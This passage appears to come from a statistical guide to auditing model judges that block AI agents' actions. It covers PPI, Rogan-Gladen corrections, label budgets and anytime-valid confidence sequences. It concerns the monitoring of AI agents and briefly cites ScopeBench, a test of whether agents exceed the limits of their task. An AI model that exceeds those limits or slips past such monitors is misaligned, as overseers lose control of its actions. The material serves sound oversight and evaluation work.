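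With a typical sample of 400 labels, the cut-off falls to 1.7%, so the judge's 2% is too high to pass. The 12 human blocks in the same sample would have been enough on their own to show that the rate is below 5%. If the auditor knew the judge's error rates exactly, the cut-off would be 2.9% and the 2% would pass easily. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from having to estimate the error rates the oracle gap. With error rates estimated from a year of reused labels, the cut-off would be 2.6%, and the 2% would still pass.

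Feng and colleagues prove when their test is more likely to certify a safe system than a test that uses the human labels alone. The judge has to be better when the true rate is lower, so the test is less likely to help with rare events. In their experiments on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the test rarely certified a system that should have failed, and it outperformed the test on human labels alone when the judge was good. Tests based on PPI usually did even better. Feng and colleagues prefer their own because it shows the user how good the judge is and whether a different one would help.

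Feng and colleagues claim in their abstract that their method controls false certification in finite samples, but their theorem allows an extra error that shrinks only as the labelled sets grow. They acknowledge that their approximations can be poor when failures are rare, and suggest exact bounds for such cases. An auditor with 12 blocked actions should use these exact bounds.

### Choosing between the two routes

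An auditor who can label a random sample of the current cases should use PPI, and should fix λ in advance if blocks are rare. The same applies when comparing systems, and each system needs its own labels.

The Rogan-Gladen formula is useful when the labels didn't come from a random draw. It can combine a collection of dangerous actions with a separate collection of harmless ones, which PPI can't do unless the auditor knows how likely each action was to be collected. Anthropic reported figures of this kind for auto mode, with a sensitivity of 83% on 52 dangerous actions and a specificity of 99.6% on 10,000 real ones. If such a judge blocked 1% of the actions it reviewed, the formula would put the true rate of dangerous actions at about 0.7%. Allowing for the uncertainty in a sensitivity measured on only 52 cases gives a range of 0.66% to 0.86%. But if the collection lacks the dangerous actions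 that nobody noticed, and the real sensitivity is 40%, the true rate would be 1.5%.

Researchers who use the correction often don't make the corrected figure their main result. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of their task, reports the uncorrected violation rate as its main result and the corrected one as a sensitivity analysis. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrects each side of a comparison separately and gets an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points, which is too wide to support a main result.

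Anyone who reuses old error rates can check the specificity with few labels, because all wrong blocks are among the blocked actions. In the example with two agents, labeling 100 of each agent's blocked actions would typically give an estimate that wrong blocks make up 0.5% of all actions for one agent and 1.0% for the other, a gap of more than three standard errors. Detecting a change in sensitivity takes far more labels.

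## How many human labels a model judge can save

In the invented month, PPI++ lowers the standard error of the human block rate from 0.85 to 0.68 points. An auditor who pays for labels will want to know how many extra labels would have done the same. The effective sample size is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without the judge. If people label a random *n* of *N* cases, and ρ is the correlation between verdicts and human labels, it is

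*n* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*)).

Here ρ² is about 0.36, so 400 labels combined with the model's verdicts give the same precision as about 627 labels alone. Even an unlimited number of verdicts would raise this only to 628. The formula assumes that the auditor knows the best λ. The effective sample size is about 585 with plain PPI and about 480 with cross-fitted PPI++, which estimates λ from the labels. For the disagreement rate, the effective sample size stays at about 400, because the verdicts can't be used to predict which of them are wrong.

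Arawjo measured the gain in simulations with 1,000 judged items. At a ρ² of 0.2, there was little gain to rely on, and in the worst setting the human labels were equivalent to only 1.06 times as many. They were equivalent to about 1.5 times as many at 0.4, and about 2.3 times as many at 0.6. He advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and dropping a judge below 0.2. The judge in the invented month has a kappa of 0.59, just short of his target. But his advice is for researchers deciding whether to use a judge at all. An operator whose judge rules on every action already has the verdicts, and can use even a small gain if λ is fixed in advance.

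### Why a judge often can't do better than double the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on these savings for a judge that marks another model's answers. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Each answer is right or wrong, and the model under evaluation gets a share *b* of them right.
2. People mark a random sample of the answers, and the judge marks a much larger number as right or wrong.
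3. The method that combines the two must be unbiased whatever the judge's error rates are, and it uses no other information about the answers.
4. Such a method can multiply the human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²).
5. The judge's marks are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers.
6. ρ² is then at most one half, so the judge can at most double the labels.

Steps 4 and 6 are theorems, and the other steps are premises. Step 4 uses the Cramér–Rao bound, which limits how precise an unbiased estimate can be, given how strongly the data depend on the unknowns. Here the unknowns are *b* and the judge's two error rates. PPI++ with the best λ reaches this bound, so no other unbiased correction can be more precise under these premises.

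Dorner and colleagues give a more general proof, for judges that report probabilities, that shows the reason for step 6 most clearly. The scores of the answers have a variance of *b*(1 − *b*), which is at most 1 − *b*. Suppose that among answers with a given mark from the judge, a share *r* are right. Knowing the mark still leaves a variance of *r*(1 − *r*). Someone who guessed "right" for each of these answers with probability *r*, and "wrong" otherwise, would be mistaken 2*r*(1 − *r*) of the time, which is twice that variance. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, such guesses across all marks are also mistaken at least 1 − *b* of the time. The remaining variance is therefore at least (1 − *b*)/2, which is at least half the original variance, and only human labels can reduce the error it adds to the estimate.

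The same algebra gives a slightly lower limit of 2*b*. For a model that gets 80% of answers right, a judge no more accurate than the model can increase the effective number of human labels by a factor of at most 1.6.

High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. A judge that blocked a random 3% of the invented month's actions would agree with the human 94% of the time and get the overall block rate right, but it would save no labels, because the auditor couldn't know the rate was right without measuring it. The saving is also small, at most 12.5%, when the judge is right only on questions that the model gets right too.

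On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, the best possible multiplier stayed below two except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, a weaker model, so the limit often held where the theorem didn't require it. When GPT-4 was the judge on MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot answers, the multiplier sometimes came close to two but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no marks raised the multiplier a little. It then slightly exceeded two when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B, but not when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

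### How to get past the limit

The limit rises when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε below one, the limit is 2/ε, so a judge with a tenth of the model's mistakes could multiply the effective number of human labels by up to 20. Dorner and colleagues expect such judges where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge.

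The limit also assumes that every case has the same chance of getting a label. Dividing MMLU into its 57 subjects barely raised the limit, and when Claude judged GPT-4, the multiplier exceeded two in only six subjects. But a good risk score can help far more when mistakes are rare. In the invented month, splitting 400 labels optimally among blocked, flagged and other actions gave a standard error of 0.41 points for both the disagreement rate and the human block rate. Random sampling would need about 1,700 labels to estimate the human block rate that precisely.

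Adding more judges of the same kind is less promising. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models answer questions about language on which people disagree. The models' combined answers matched the spread of human opinion only about as well as the answers of two to four randomly chosen people would. Li, Yu and Li extrapolate that an unlimited number of similar models would match it no better than four people would. The study didn't measure how many labels judges save in an audit, but the limit it found is relevant to audits because judges that share the same errors add little to ρ. Replacing one or two strong but redundant models in a small panel with weaker, less similar ones made the panel more diverse and more accurate.

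### When the human defines the right answer

Dorner and colleagues considered a new model that is right more often than its judge. Their fifth step less clearly applies to a judge that predicts human approval, because an action is "right" here if the human would allow it.

On one reading the result applies unchanged, because its proof is arithmetic and doesn't depend on who defines the right answer. In the invented month, *b* is the 97% of actions that a human would allow, which is also how often a judge that allowed everything would agree with the human. The limit of two therefore applies to any judge that agrees with the human at most 97% of the time. The judge in the example agrees 98% of the time, so it is narrowly exempt. It makes 2,000 mistakes, and the agents take 3,000 actions that a human would block, so ε is two-thirds and the limit is three, well above the 1.57 that the judge achieves.

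The limit would apply again if agents were safer. In the earlier example where a human would block only 0.3% of actions, the judge agrees with the human on 99.3% of actions, less than the 99.7% that a judge would reach by allowing everything. With this judge, 400 labels give only as precise an estimate as about 450 labels would without it.

On the other reading, the reason for expecting a weak judge no longer applies. A judge of approval only has to predict what a particular person would say about a fix to a program, not know the best fix, and its developers can train it on that person's past decisions. This makes it the kind of specialised judge that Dorner and colleagues list as an exception. Christiano's excellent predictor would be an extreme case.

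The arithmetic always holds, but whether the judge makes fewer mistakes than the agent depends on the task. The judge can probably predict a human's verdict easily for a command that deletes a database. But for a change that an engineer would approve only after a day of study, the judge may need much of the engineer's skill, and a new agent could again be more capable than the judge.

Inconsistent human labels also limit how much a judge can help. If labellers got a random 1% of the month's actions wrong, even a judge that always matched a careful person would have a ρ² of only 0.74 with their labels, and could increase the effective number of labels by a factor of at most 3.8.

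### Why only 6 of 56 pairs beat a direct audit

Choi and colleagues found much smaller savings in October 2026, using the Rogan-Gladen formula instead of PPI. Eight models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, and each then judged the answers of the other seven, which gave 56 pairs. For each pair, Choi and colleagues compared the number of human labels needed to measure the judge's error rates with the number a direct random audit would need for the same precision. The judge saved labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which has questions about images.

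Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but its ratio was 0.25, so using it would take four times as many human labels as using human labels alone. GPT-5.5 correctly judged 89% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, and had the highest ratio, 1.45.

If the evaluated model gets a share *t* of answers right, and the judge accepts a share *s* of the right answers and *w* of the wrong ones, the ratio is

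*t*(1 − *t*)(*s* − *w*)² / [ *t*√(*s*(1 − *s*)) + (1 − *t*)√(*w*(1 − *w*)) ]².

GPT-5.5 answered 80.54% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted everything would already be right 81% of the time. A judge that accepted 95% of the right answers and 61% of the wrong ones would be right 84% of the time. But *s* − *w* would be only 0.34, and the formula gives a ratio of 0.25. (These two rates are invented to fit the published figures.)

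The comparison favors the judge in one way, by assuming that the auditor can choose the best mix of right and wrong answers to label and leaving out the work of finding them. Even so, the judge in the invented month has a ratio of almost exactly 1.

Judges could still be useful for those 50 of the 56 pairs, because PPI++ makes better use of the same labels than the Rogan-Gladen formula does, as Chen and colleagues showed. With the invented rates above, ρ² is about 0.18, so PPI++ would need about 18% fewer labels than a direct audit. The Rogan-Gladen formula, using the same judge, would need four times as many labels as a direct audit.

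### When judge calls cost money

Choi and colleagues also calculated the break-even price of a human label, above which paying for the judge's verdicts saves money. This price doesn't depend on how precise the estimate must be. At October 2026 prices, GPT-5.5 was worth using on Llama 3.1 8B if a human label cost more than about $0.09. For the other five pairs, the break-even prices were about $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55. The last price is so high because that pair saves very few labels. For the 50 pairs with a ratio below one, this method wouldn't save money at any price of human labels.

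With PPI, the auditor can also choose what share of the judged cases to send to people. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share for a fixed budget. Let *c* be the price of a verdict divided by the price of a human label, *D* the disagreement rate and *V* the variance of the human labels. The best share is

√( *c* × *D* / (*V* − *D*) ),

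unless *D* is greater than *V*/(1 + *c*), in which case the auditor should ignore the judge and buy only human labels.

Suppose a human label costs $4 and a verdict one cent. With the invented month's *D* of 0.02 and *V* of 0.0291, the best share is 7.4%. A budget of $1,600 then buys about 5,220 verdicts and 387 labels, with a standard error of 0.73 points, compared with 0.85 for 400 labels and no verdicts. Compared with buying no verdicts at all, the judge would stop being worth its price if a verdict cost more than about 9% of a label, or 37 cents. (The rule above would still use the judge at that price, because it counts the cost of a verdict on every case, even if a person labels them all.)

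Angelopoulos and colleagues also let the audit probability vary from case to case. It should rise in proportion to the square root of the judge's expected squared error, up to a threshold above which a person labels every case. But nobody knows these errors at the start, and the judge's estimates of its uncertainty may be poor.

An operator whose judge already rules on every action can use those verdicts in the audit at no extra cost. Cost matters when the audit needs something more, such as a second model to score risk.

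### Planning a label budget

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the calculation round and asks how many human reviews a study needs. If *n*\* labels would be enough without the judge, the number needed with it is

*n*\*(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² *n*\*/*N*).

This is the effective sample size formula solved for *n*. To reach an effective sample size of 200 labels with a ρ² of 0.70, a study with 2,000 verdicts needs 65 human labels. Adding more verdicts cannot reduce that below 60.

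Kim also considers a study where the judge is better on some cases than others. In one example, ρ² is 0.8 for 500 cases and 0.3 for another 500, and the target is again 200. The best split of labels between the two groups needs 94 labels, while a poor one needs 195. Sampling both groups at the same rate needs about 101 by Kim's formula, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding a bad split.

Kim warns that a pilot study may overestimate ρ², leaving the main study with too few labels. The risk is greatest when blocks are rare. A typical sample of 400 actions from the invented month contains six that both the judge and the human would block. If the sample contained four instead, the estimated ρ² would be about 0.26, and with eight it would be 0.44.

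Suppose the operator has $4,000 for next month's audit, and labels cost $4 each. The plan could go like this:

1. **Set the target.** The operator wants to know the human block rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence.
2. **Work out the labels needed without the judge.** If the rate is about 3%, this takes 0.03 × 0.97 × (1.96/0.01)², or 1,118 labels. They would cost $4,472, which is over budget.
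3. **Choose a cautious ρ².** Last month's audit suggested 0.36, so the auditor plans with 0.25.
4. **Work out the labels needed with the judge.** Kim's formula gives 841, at a cost of $3,364.
5. **Spend the rest on checking the labels.** The remaining $636 pays for 159 more decisions, which can go to planted actions with known answers and to second opinions.
6. **Fix the method before labelling starts.** The auditor draws the 841 actions at random and sets λ from earlier audits. As Arawjo advises, nobody uses these labels to adjust the judge before the estimate is final.

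If ρ² turns out to be 0.36 instead of the planned 0.25, the margin will be about 0.92 points instead of one. If ρ² is only 0.1, the margin will be 1.09 points, so a wrong guess about ρ² changes the margin little. A wrong guess about the block rate can matter more. If the true rate is 4%, the margin will be 1.15 points even when ρ² is 0.25.

The operator could also pay one cent per action to have a second model score the risk of the 98,000 allowed actions, which would cost $980, the same as 245 labels. If the score were as good as the one in the earlier example, 263 labels would be enough for the one-point margin, and the total cost would fall to about $2,030. But only about 168 of those labels would come from the low-risk group, and more than half of samples that size from the group would contain no missed action, which would make the interval too narrow. Spending the same $3,364 as before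 would be safer. It would pay for the scores and 596 labels and give a margin of about 0.66 points, although the low-risk sample would still contain no missed action about 30% of the time.

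## Intervals that stay valid while labels keep arriving

The operator's plan for next month sets the sample size at 841 labels in advance. But the labels come back a few at a time, and an auditor who sees them will be tempted to update the interval after each one and stop as soon as the result looks good. None of the ordinary intervals described so far keeps its coverage guarantee if the auditor does this.

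Suppose a judge disagrees with humans on exactly 1% of cases, and an auditor wants to show that the rate is below 1%. The 95% upper limit falls below 1% after 299 labels with no disagreements, which happens by luck 5% of the time. An auditor who gets a disagreement can try again at 473 labels with one disagreement, at 628 with two, and so on. The chance of wrongly passing the judge then rises to 7.6% by the 473rd label, about 9% by the 628th and about 13% by the 1,049th, even though the auditor hasn't thrown away any labels or hidden a bad result.

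Two-sided intervals have the same problem when they are recomputed as labels arrive. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated that, for normally distributed measurements, a researcher who computes the usual 95% interval after each of five equal batches has a 14% chance that at least one interval misses the true value. The chance rises to 19% with ten batches and 37% with a hundred. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, simulated 10,000 sequences of coin tosses and found that the share in which the usual interval had missed at least once kept rising as the tosses went on.

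Each new label changes the estimate slightly, and the recomputed interval may miss the true value. Neighbouring intervals share most of their labels, so misses cluster and the chance of at least one miss rises slowly, but it never stops rising. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the distance between the estimate and the truth, measured in standard errors, will eventually exceed any fixed number, including the 1.96 used for a 95% interval. An auditor who keeps adding labels and checking the interval is therefore certain to see a misleading one eventually. Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces the complaint to William Feller, who noticed the practice in 1940 in research on extrasensory perception.

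### One guarantee for every look

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each label, that all contain the true value together with a stated probability. If *p* is the true rate and *Cₙ* is the interval after *n* labels, the two guarantees are

- ordinary interval: for every *n*, P(*p* is in *Cₙ*) ≥ 95%
- confidence sequence: P(for every *n*, *p* is in *Cₙ*) ≥ 95%.

The two guarantees differ only in where "for every *n*" appears. With ordinary intervals, a different 5% of samples can give an interval that misses the true value at each *n*, and over time these can add up to nearly all samples. With a confidence sequence, at most 5% of samples give an interval that misses the true value at any *n*. The idea goes back at least to a 1967 paper by Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins, *Confidence sequences for mean, variance, and median*.

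An audit stops only once, but an auditor who may stop for any reason still needs a guarantee that covers every sample size at once. *Confidence sequences* (Ramdas, 2018) gives a short proof. The auditor's guarantee must hold under every stopping rule, and the worst rule is to stop the first time the interval misses the truth. Nobody could follow that rule on purpose, because it requires knowing the truth. But if the interval is still right 95% of the time under that rule, then 95% of the time it never misses.

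### Testing a hypothesis by betting against it

One way to build a confidence sequence is to bet imaginary money against a hypothesis and see whether the bets pay. For the hypothesis that the disagreement rate is 1%, the game goes like this:

1. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each label, the bettor stakes some share of this wealth on whether the human will disagree with the judge. The odds are the ones that would be fair if the rate were 1%, so a winning bet on a disagreement pays 99 to 1.
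3. The label arrives, and the bettor wins or loses the stake.
4. The bettor carries the new wealth into the next round.
5. If the wealth ever reaches 20, the auditor rejects the hypothesis.

If the true rate is 1%, every bet is fair, so no strategy makes money on average, even one that uses all the earlier labels to choose the next stake. The bettor never stakes more than their current wealth, so it can't become negative.

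Ville's inequality, from Jean Ville's 1939 doctoral thesis, uses these two facts to limit the chance that the bettor ever reaches 20. Suppose the bettor quits on reaching 20 and otherwise plays on. Because the game is fair, the expected wealth at the end is at most 1. If the bettor reaches 20 with probability *q*, those runs alone contribute at least 20*q* to the expected wealth. So 20*q* is at most 1, and *q* is at most 5%. This limit covers the whole game, however long it lasts, so the auditor can check the wealth after every label without raising the risk of error above 5%. An auditor who wants a 1% risk waits until the wealth reaches 100.

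### An alarm for a judge that has got worse

Suppose the operator will accept a disagreement rate of up to 1% and worries that it may be around 3%. The auditor tests "disagreement is at most 1%" by betting about 2% of the current wealth each time that the next label will show a disagreement. A disagreement multiplies the wealth by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and an agreement multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. Each factor is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result at a rate of 3% divided by its probability at 1%. Ramdas and colleagues explain that this is the best bet against a specific alternative because it makes the logarithm of the wealth grow fastest if the alternative is true. If the true rate is below 1%, the bets lose money on average, so the guarantee covers every rate up to 1%.

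At a true rate of 3%, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) = 0.0132

per label. It has to reach ln 20, which is about 3.00, and this takes roughly 230 labels. (The average is nearer 260, because the last disagreement usually carries the wealth well past 20.) The auditor doesn't need to keep track of the wealth. The alarm goes off at the third disagreement if it comes within the first 17 labels, at the fourth if it comes within 72, at the fifth within 127, at the sixth within 182 and at the seventh within 237.

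A bet aimed at 3% is slow to catch smaller problems. By the same calculation, the judge in the invented month, whose disagreement rate is 2%, would set off the alarm only after about 1,500 labels, or nearly four months at 400 a month. If the auditor aims the bet at 2% instead, a disagreement doubles the wealth and an agreement multiplies it by 0.99. The alarm then takes about 770 labels at a true rate of 2% and about 270 at 3%. Aiming at the smallest rise that would matter delays the alarm only slightly when the actual rise is larger.

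### A certificate for a good judge

To certify that the judge disagrees with humans on fewer than 1% of cases, the auditor tests the opposite hypothesis, "disagreement is at least 1%", and bets on agreement. A stake of 99 wins only 1. If the bettor stakes everything each time, the wealth is multiplied by 1/0.99 at every agreement and reaches 20 times its starting value after 299 agreements in a row. A fixed sample also needs 299, so in this case checking after every label requires no extra labels. But a single disagreement reduces the wealth to zero, and it stays there however many agreements follow.

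A more cautious bettor stakes only a share *s* of the wealth. Each agreement then multiplies the wealth by 1 + *s*/99, and each disagreement multiplies it by 1 − *s*. The table shows how many labels the certificate requires if any disagreements come early.

| Share staked on agreement | No disagreements | One disagreement | Two disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 299 | never | never |
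| 90% | 332 | 587 | 842 |
| Half | 595 | 734 | 872 |
| Fixed sample, with the number of disagreements allowed chosen in advance | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The best stake depends on how good the judge is. If the true rate is 0.1%, a bettor who stakes 90% gets the certificate after about 445 labels on average, while one who stakes half needs about 690. If the true rate is 0.5%, staking half takes about 1,900 labels, which is roughly what a fixed-sample test needs to pass such a judge four times in five. At that rate, staking 90% would lose money in the long run, even though the judge is good enough to be certified.

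An auditor who doesn't know how good the judge is can divide the starting wealth among several strategies and add up the results. Statisticians call this the method of mixtures. The total is still the wealth from a fair game, so Ville's inequality still applies, and the strategies that suit the judge will eventually make up most of the total. The auditor can also change the stake as labels come in, for example by lowering it after a disagreement. The only restriction is that the stake on a label must not depend on that label.

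### From bets to an interval

The alarm and the certificate each test one limit. To get an interval, the auditor plays a separate game against every candidate rate, at odds that would be fair if that rate were true, and keeps the rates against which the wealth has not yet reached 20. In the game against the true rate, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so there is at least a 95% chance that the true rate is never excluded, however many labels arrive. The number of games doesn't affect this guarantee, because only the game against the true rate can exclude it.

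Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, work this out in detail for any quantity with known limits, including quality ratings and yes-or-no labels. They also prove that the auditor may permanently rule out a rate once the wealth in its game reaches 20, which keeps the range from ever widening.

Each game needs a betting strategy. A simple one is to predict the next label from the earlier ones. After *n* labels with *k* disagreements, let

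*r* = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 50)

be the predicted chance that the next label is a disagreement, as if the auditor had started with one disagreement in 50 labels. In the game against the rate *m*, a disagreement multiplies the wealth by *r*/*m* and an agreement multiplies it by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *m*). For samples with a disagreement rate of exactly 2%, the results are these:

| Labels | Disagreements | Exact interval, sample size fixed in advance | Confidence sequence |
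|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.2% to 7.0% | 0.1% to 8.2% |
| 400 | 8 | 0.9% to 3.9% | 0.6% to 4.7% |
| 800 | 16 | 1.1% to 3.2% | 0.9% to 3.9% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 1.4% to 2.8% | 1.1% to 3.3% |

At 400 labels, the confidence sequence is about a third wider than the exact interval. It takes 800 labels to become as narrow as the exact interval is at 400.

The starting guess affects the interval's width but not its guarantee. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses a standard rule that predicts (*k* + ½)/(*n* + 1), which starts from a disagreement rate of 50%. This is sensible for someone with no idea of the rate, but for eight disagreements in 400 labels it gives a wide range of 0.4% to 5.5%, because the bettor loses money on the early labels while learning that disagreements are rare.

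These games assume that the disagreement rate stays the same. If it might change, the auditor can instead estimate its average over the labels so far. Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, give an explicit formula that does this without the separate games. They found that its intervals were narrower than those from any other explicit formula they compared, for up to about a million observations. Other confidence sequences, such as the one in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, combine human labels with the judge's verdicts. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, prove that such a sequence can stay valid when human labels arrive late.

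### Drawing from a fixed batch

The invented month is a fixed batch of 100,000 actions, and the auditor never labels the same action twice. Each label therefore slightly changes the odds for the rest. If a batch of *N* actions contains *D* disagreements, and the first *t* labels have found *k* of them, the chance that the next label is a disagreement is

(*D* − *k*) / (*N* − *t*).

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas keep each bet fair by first recalculating the odds from this formula. This makes a negligible difference when 400 of 100,000 actions are labelled. In a batch of 1,000, certifying fewer than ten disagreements takes 258 labels with no disagreements, instead of 299. Once the auditor has labelled the whole batch, the interval contains only the true rate.

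Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, tested several methods for estimating the share of wrong labels among 33,403 species labels from wildlife records in Kenya. Estimating the share to within two percentage points, with 95.5% confidence, typically took 4,021 expert reviews with an older confidence sequence and 603 with ATLAS, the researchers' own sequence. A fixed sample needed 1,481 reviews with the usual bell-curve approximation and 4,154 with Serfling's bound, which is guaranteed for any data.

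ATLAS sorts the records by species label and camera station, predicts the error rate in each group and assigns more reviews to the groups where its predictions are most uncertain. A fixed-sample audit could do much the same, so those numbers don't show that a confidence sequence needs fewer reviews than a fixed sample. On this batch, choosing which records to review saved far more reviews than continuous checking added.

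### Election audits as a model

Statisticians have developed this kind of audit furthest for elections. A voting machine reports a winner, and officials have a trustworthy paper record of the votes. In a risk-limiting audit, they draw ballots at random and test the hypothesis that the reported winner did not win. Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021) run such audits with confidence sequences in *RiLACS*. Each ballot scores 1 if it is for the reported winner, 0 if it is for the loser and ½ if it is for neither, so the reported winner won if the average over all ballots is above ½.

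The officials keep drawing ballots until the lower end of the confidence sequence rises above ½, and then they certify the result. If that never happens, they count every ballot by hand. With a risk limit of 5%, a wrong result has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full count, which corrects it. A correct result is always certified in the end. The officials can switch to a full count at any point, or keep sampling after certifying the result, without raising the risk.

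The Liberal candidate in the Canadian riding (electoral district) of Waterloo received 31,085 of 63,708 votes in 2019. Waudby-Smith and colleagues simulated an audit from the official totals, and about 160 ballots were enough to confirm the win against all six rivals at once. Making six comparisons didn't require a stricter standard for each one. If the reported winner didn't win, at least one rival received at least as many votes, and officials would certify the result only if the sample misled them about that rival too.

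One betting strategy in *RiLACS* sets the stake from the reported margin, which shortens the audit when the reported totals are about right. Large errors in the totals can make the audit much longer, but they don't make a wrong winner more likely to pass. An auditor of a judge could likewise set the stake from last month's disagreement rate.

For a judge, the claim to certify would be that it disagrees with humans on fewer than, say, 1% of cases. As in an election audit, the auditor would treat the claim as unproven until the labels supported it. A full count is harder to copy from elections, because reviewing all 100,000 actions at $4 a label would cost $400,000. The operator therefore has to decide in advance what happens if the budget runs out before the claim is certified. The operator could, for example, let the judge decide fewer cases and escalate the rest to people.

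### The price, and whether anyone keeps to a fixed sample

Howard and colleagues show that one of their confidence sequences stays less than twice as wide as the usual fixed-sample interval while the sample grows by a factor of 100,000. This is possible because the widening needed to cover every future look at the data can grow very slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the sample size. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas point out that even for a sample size of 10⁸⁰, the number of atoms in the universe, this double logarithm is only about 5.2.

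An auditor with a limited labeling budget needs intervals that stay valid only until the budget runs out. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) constructs intervals that are valid at every look between a starting sample size and a chosen multiple of it. A multiple of one gives the ordinary interval, and larger multiples give wider intervals. Clinical trials have long used a related approach, the group sequential design, in which researchers plan a small number of looks. For four equally spaced looks, Pocock's version uses 2.36 standard errors at every look instead of 1.96, which makes the intervals 20% wider. The O'Brien–Fleming version uses only 2.02 at the last look but more than 4 at the first, so trials using it rarely stop very early.

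Like the simple interval, these methods rely on a bell-curve approximation, which can be inaccurate when disagreements are rare. In that case, an auditor who has promised a guarantee should use the betting method instead.

Someone who will label 400 cases, check the result once and stop has no reason to use a confidence sequence, but researchers often don't keep to such plans. Ramdas and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. They also describe a well-known study that reported benefits from "power posing". Its lead author later disavowed the conclusion, partly because the team had checked the effect after about 25 subjects, then after 10 more, then 7, then 5. She wrote that this approach had "seemed like saving money" at the time.

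An operator who wants to deploy a judge has a similar incentive to stop labeling when the judge looks good and to ask for more labels when it doesn't. If the operator is likely to do this, the ordinary interval's narrower range is misleading, because the interval's method no longer captures the true value 95% of the time.

A confidence sequence stays valid no matter when the auditor stops, but the estimate inside it can still be biased. Auditors who stop when they have found few disagreements will, on average, report too low a disagreement rate, and Ramdas notes that nobody can explicitly correct for this without knowing the stopping rule. An auditor who stops after 299 labels with no disagreements should therefore report the upper limit of 1%, not the estimate of zero.

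## Running a continuous audit of a judge in use

An auditor who waits for the end of the month to draw a sample may leave a bad judge in charge for weeks. The alternative is to run the audit action by action, as the judge works:

1. The judge gives its verdict, and the system acts on it.
2. The system sets an audit probability for the action and logs it.
3. The system draws a random number. If the draw picks the action, a person labels it without seeing the verdict.
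4. The label, weighted by one over the audit probability, updates the estimate and the confidence sequence.

Earlier sections covered these steps separately. When they are run together, the labels collected so far can help choose which actions people see next.

### How AAELI counts and chooses cases

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (November 2026) describes AAELI, a complete method of this kind. It estimates the average human label in a stream of cases, such as the share on which a person would agree with a judge. AAELI first runs several cheap models on every case, then uses the human labels collected so far to learn how to predict the human label from the models' outputs.

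Let *f* be this prediction, *π* the audit probability and *y* the human label, and let *R* be 1 if a person labels the case and 0 if not. The case then adds the score

*f* + (*R* / *π*)(*y* − *f*).

Each case's score is its prediction, plus a weighted correction if a human labelled the case. This is prediction-powered inference applied one case at a time. AAELI also rescales the predictions using only earlier cases, much as λ does in PPI++. It then uses a betting method to build a confidence sequence from the scores.

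The probability of auditing a case is proportional to the predicted standard deviation of its human label, which is Neyman allocation applied to single cases. A case with a predicted 50% chance of a "yes" is about 3.6 times as likely to go to a person as one with a 98% chance. AAELI audits cases at random until it has 30 labels to learn from. It scales the probabilities to fit the label budget.

The auditing rule depends on how uncertain the human label is, and a judge's own uncertainty was a poor substitute for this. In simulations, the learned rule needed about 10% fewer labels than random auditing. Auditing the cases where the models had low confidence did no better than random auditing, and auditing those where they disagreed with one another did markedly worse.

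Each case's chance of an audit must stay at or above a fixed floor, which was 5% in most of the experiments. A 5% floor means that any case can be audited and that no label counts as more than 20 cases. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for leaderboards that rank models by human preference. Unless the judge is perfect, the platform must keep choosing some comparisons at random to get reliable intervals.

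### Why the judge may be wrong and the audit rule may learn

Suppose the prediction for a case is 0.7 and the audit probability is 20%. If a person would answer 0, the case's score is 0.7 without an audit and 0.7 − 5 × 0.7 = −2.8 with one. Weighted by the audit probability, the average score is 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 2.8 = 0. If a person would answer 1, the scores are 0.7 and 2.2, which average 1 with the same weights. The average equals the human label in both cases, and would for any prediction, because the prediction cancels out. AAELI's guarantee therefore needs no assumption about the models' accuracy, their calibration or whether they make the same mistakes.

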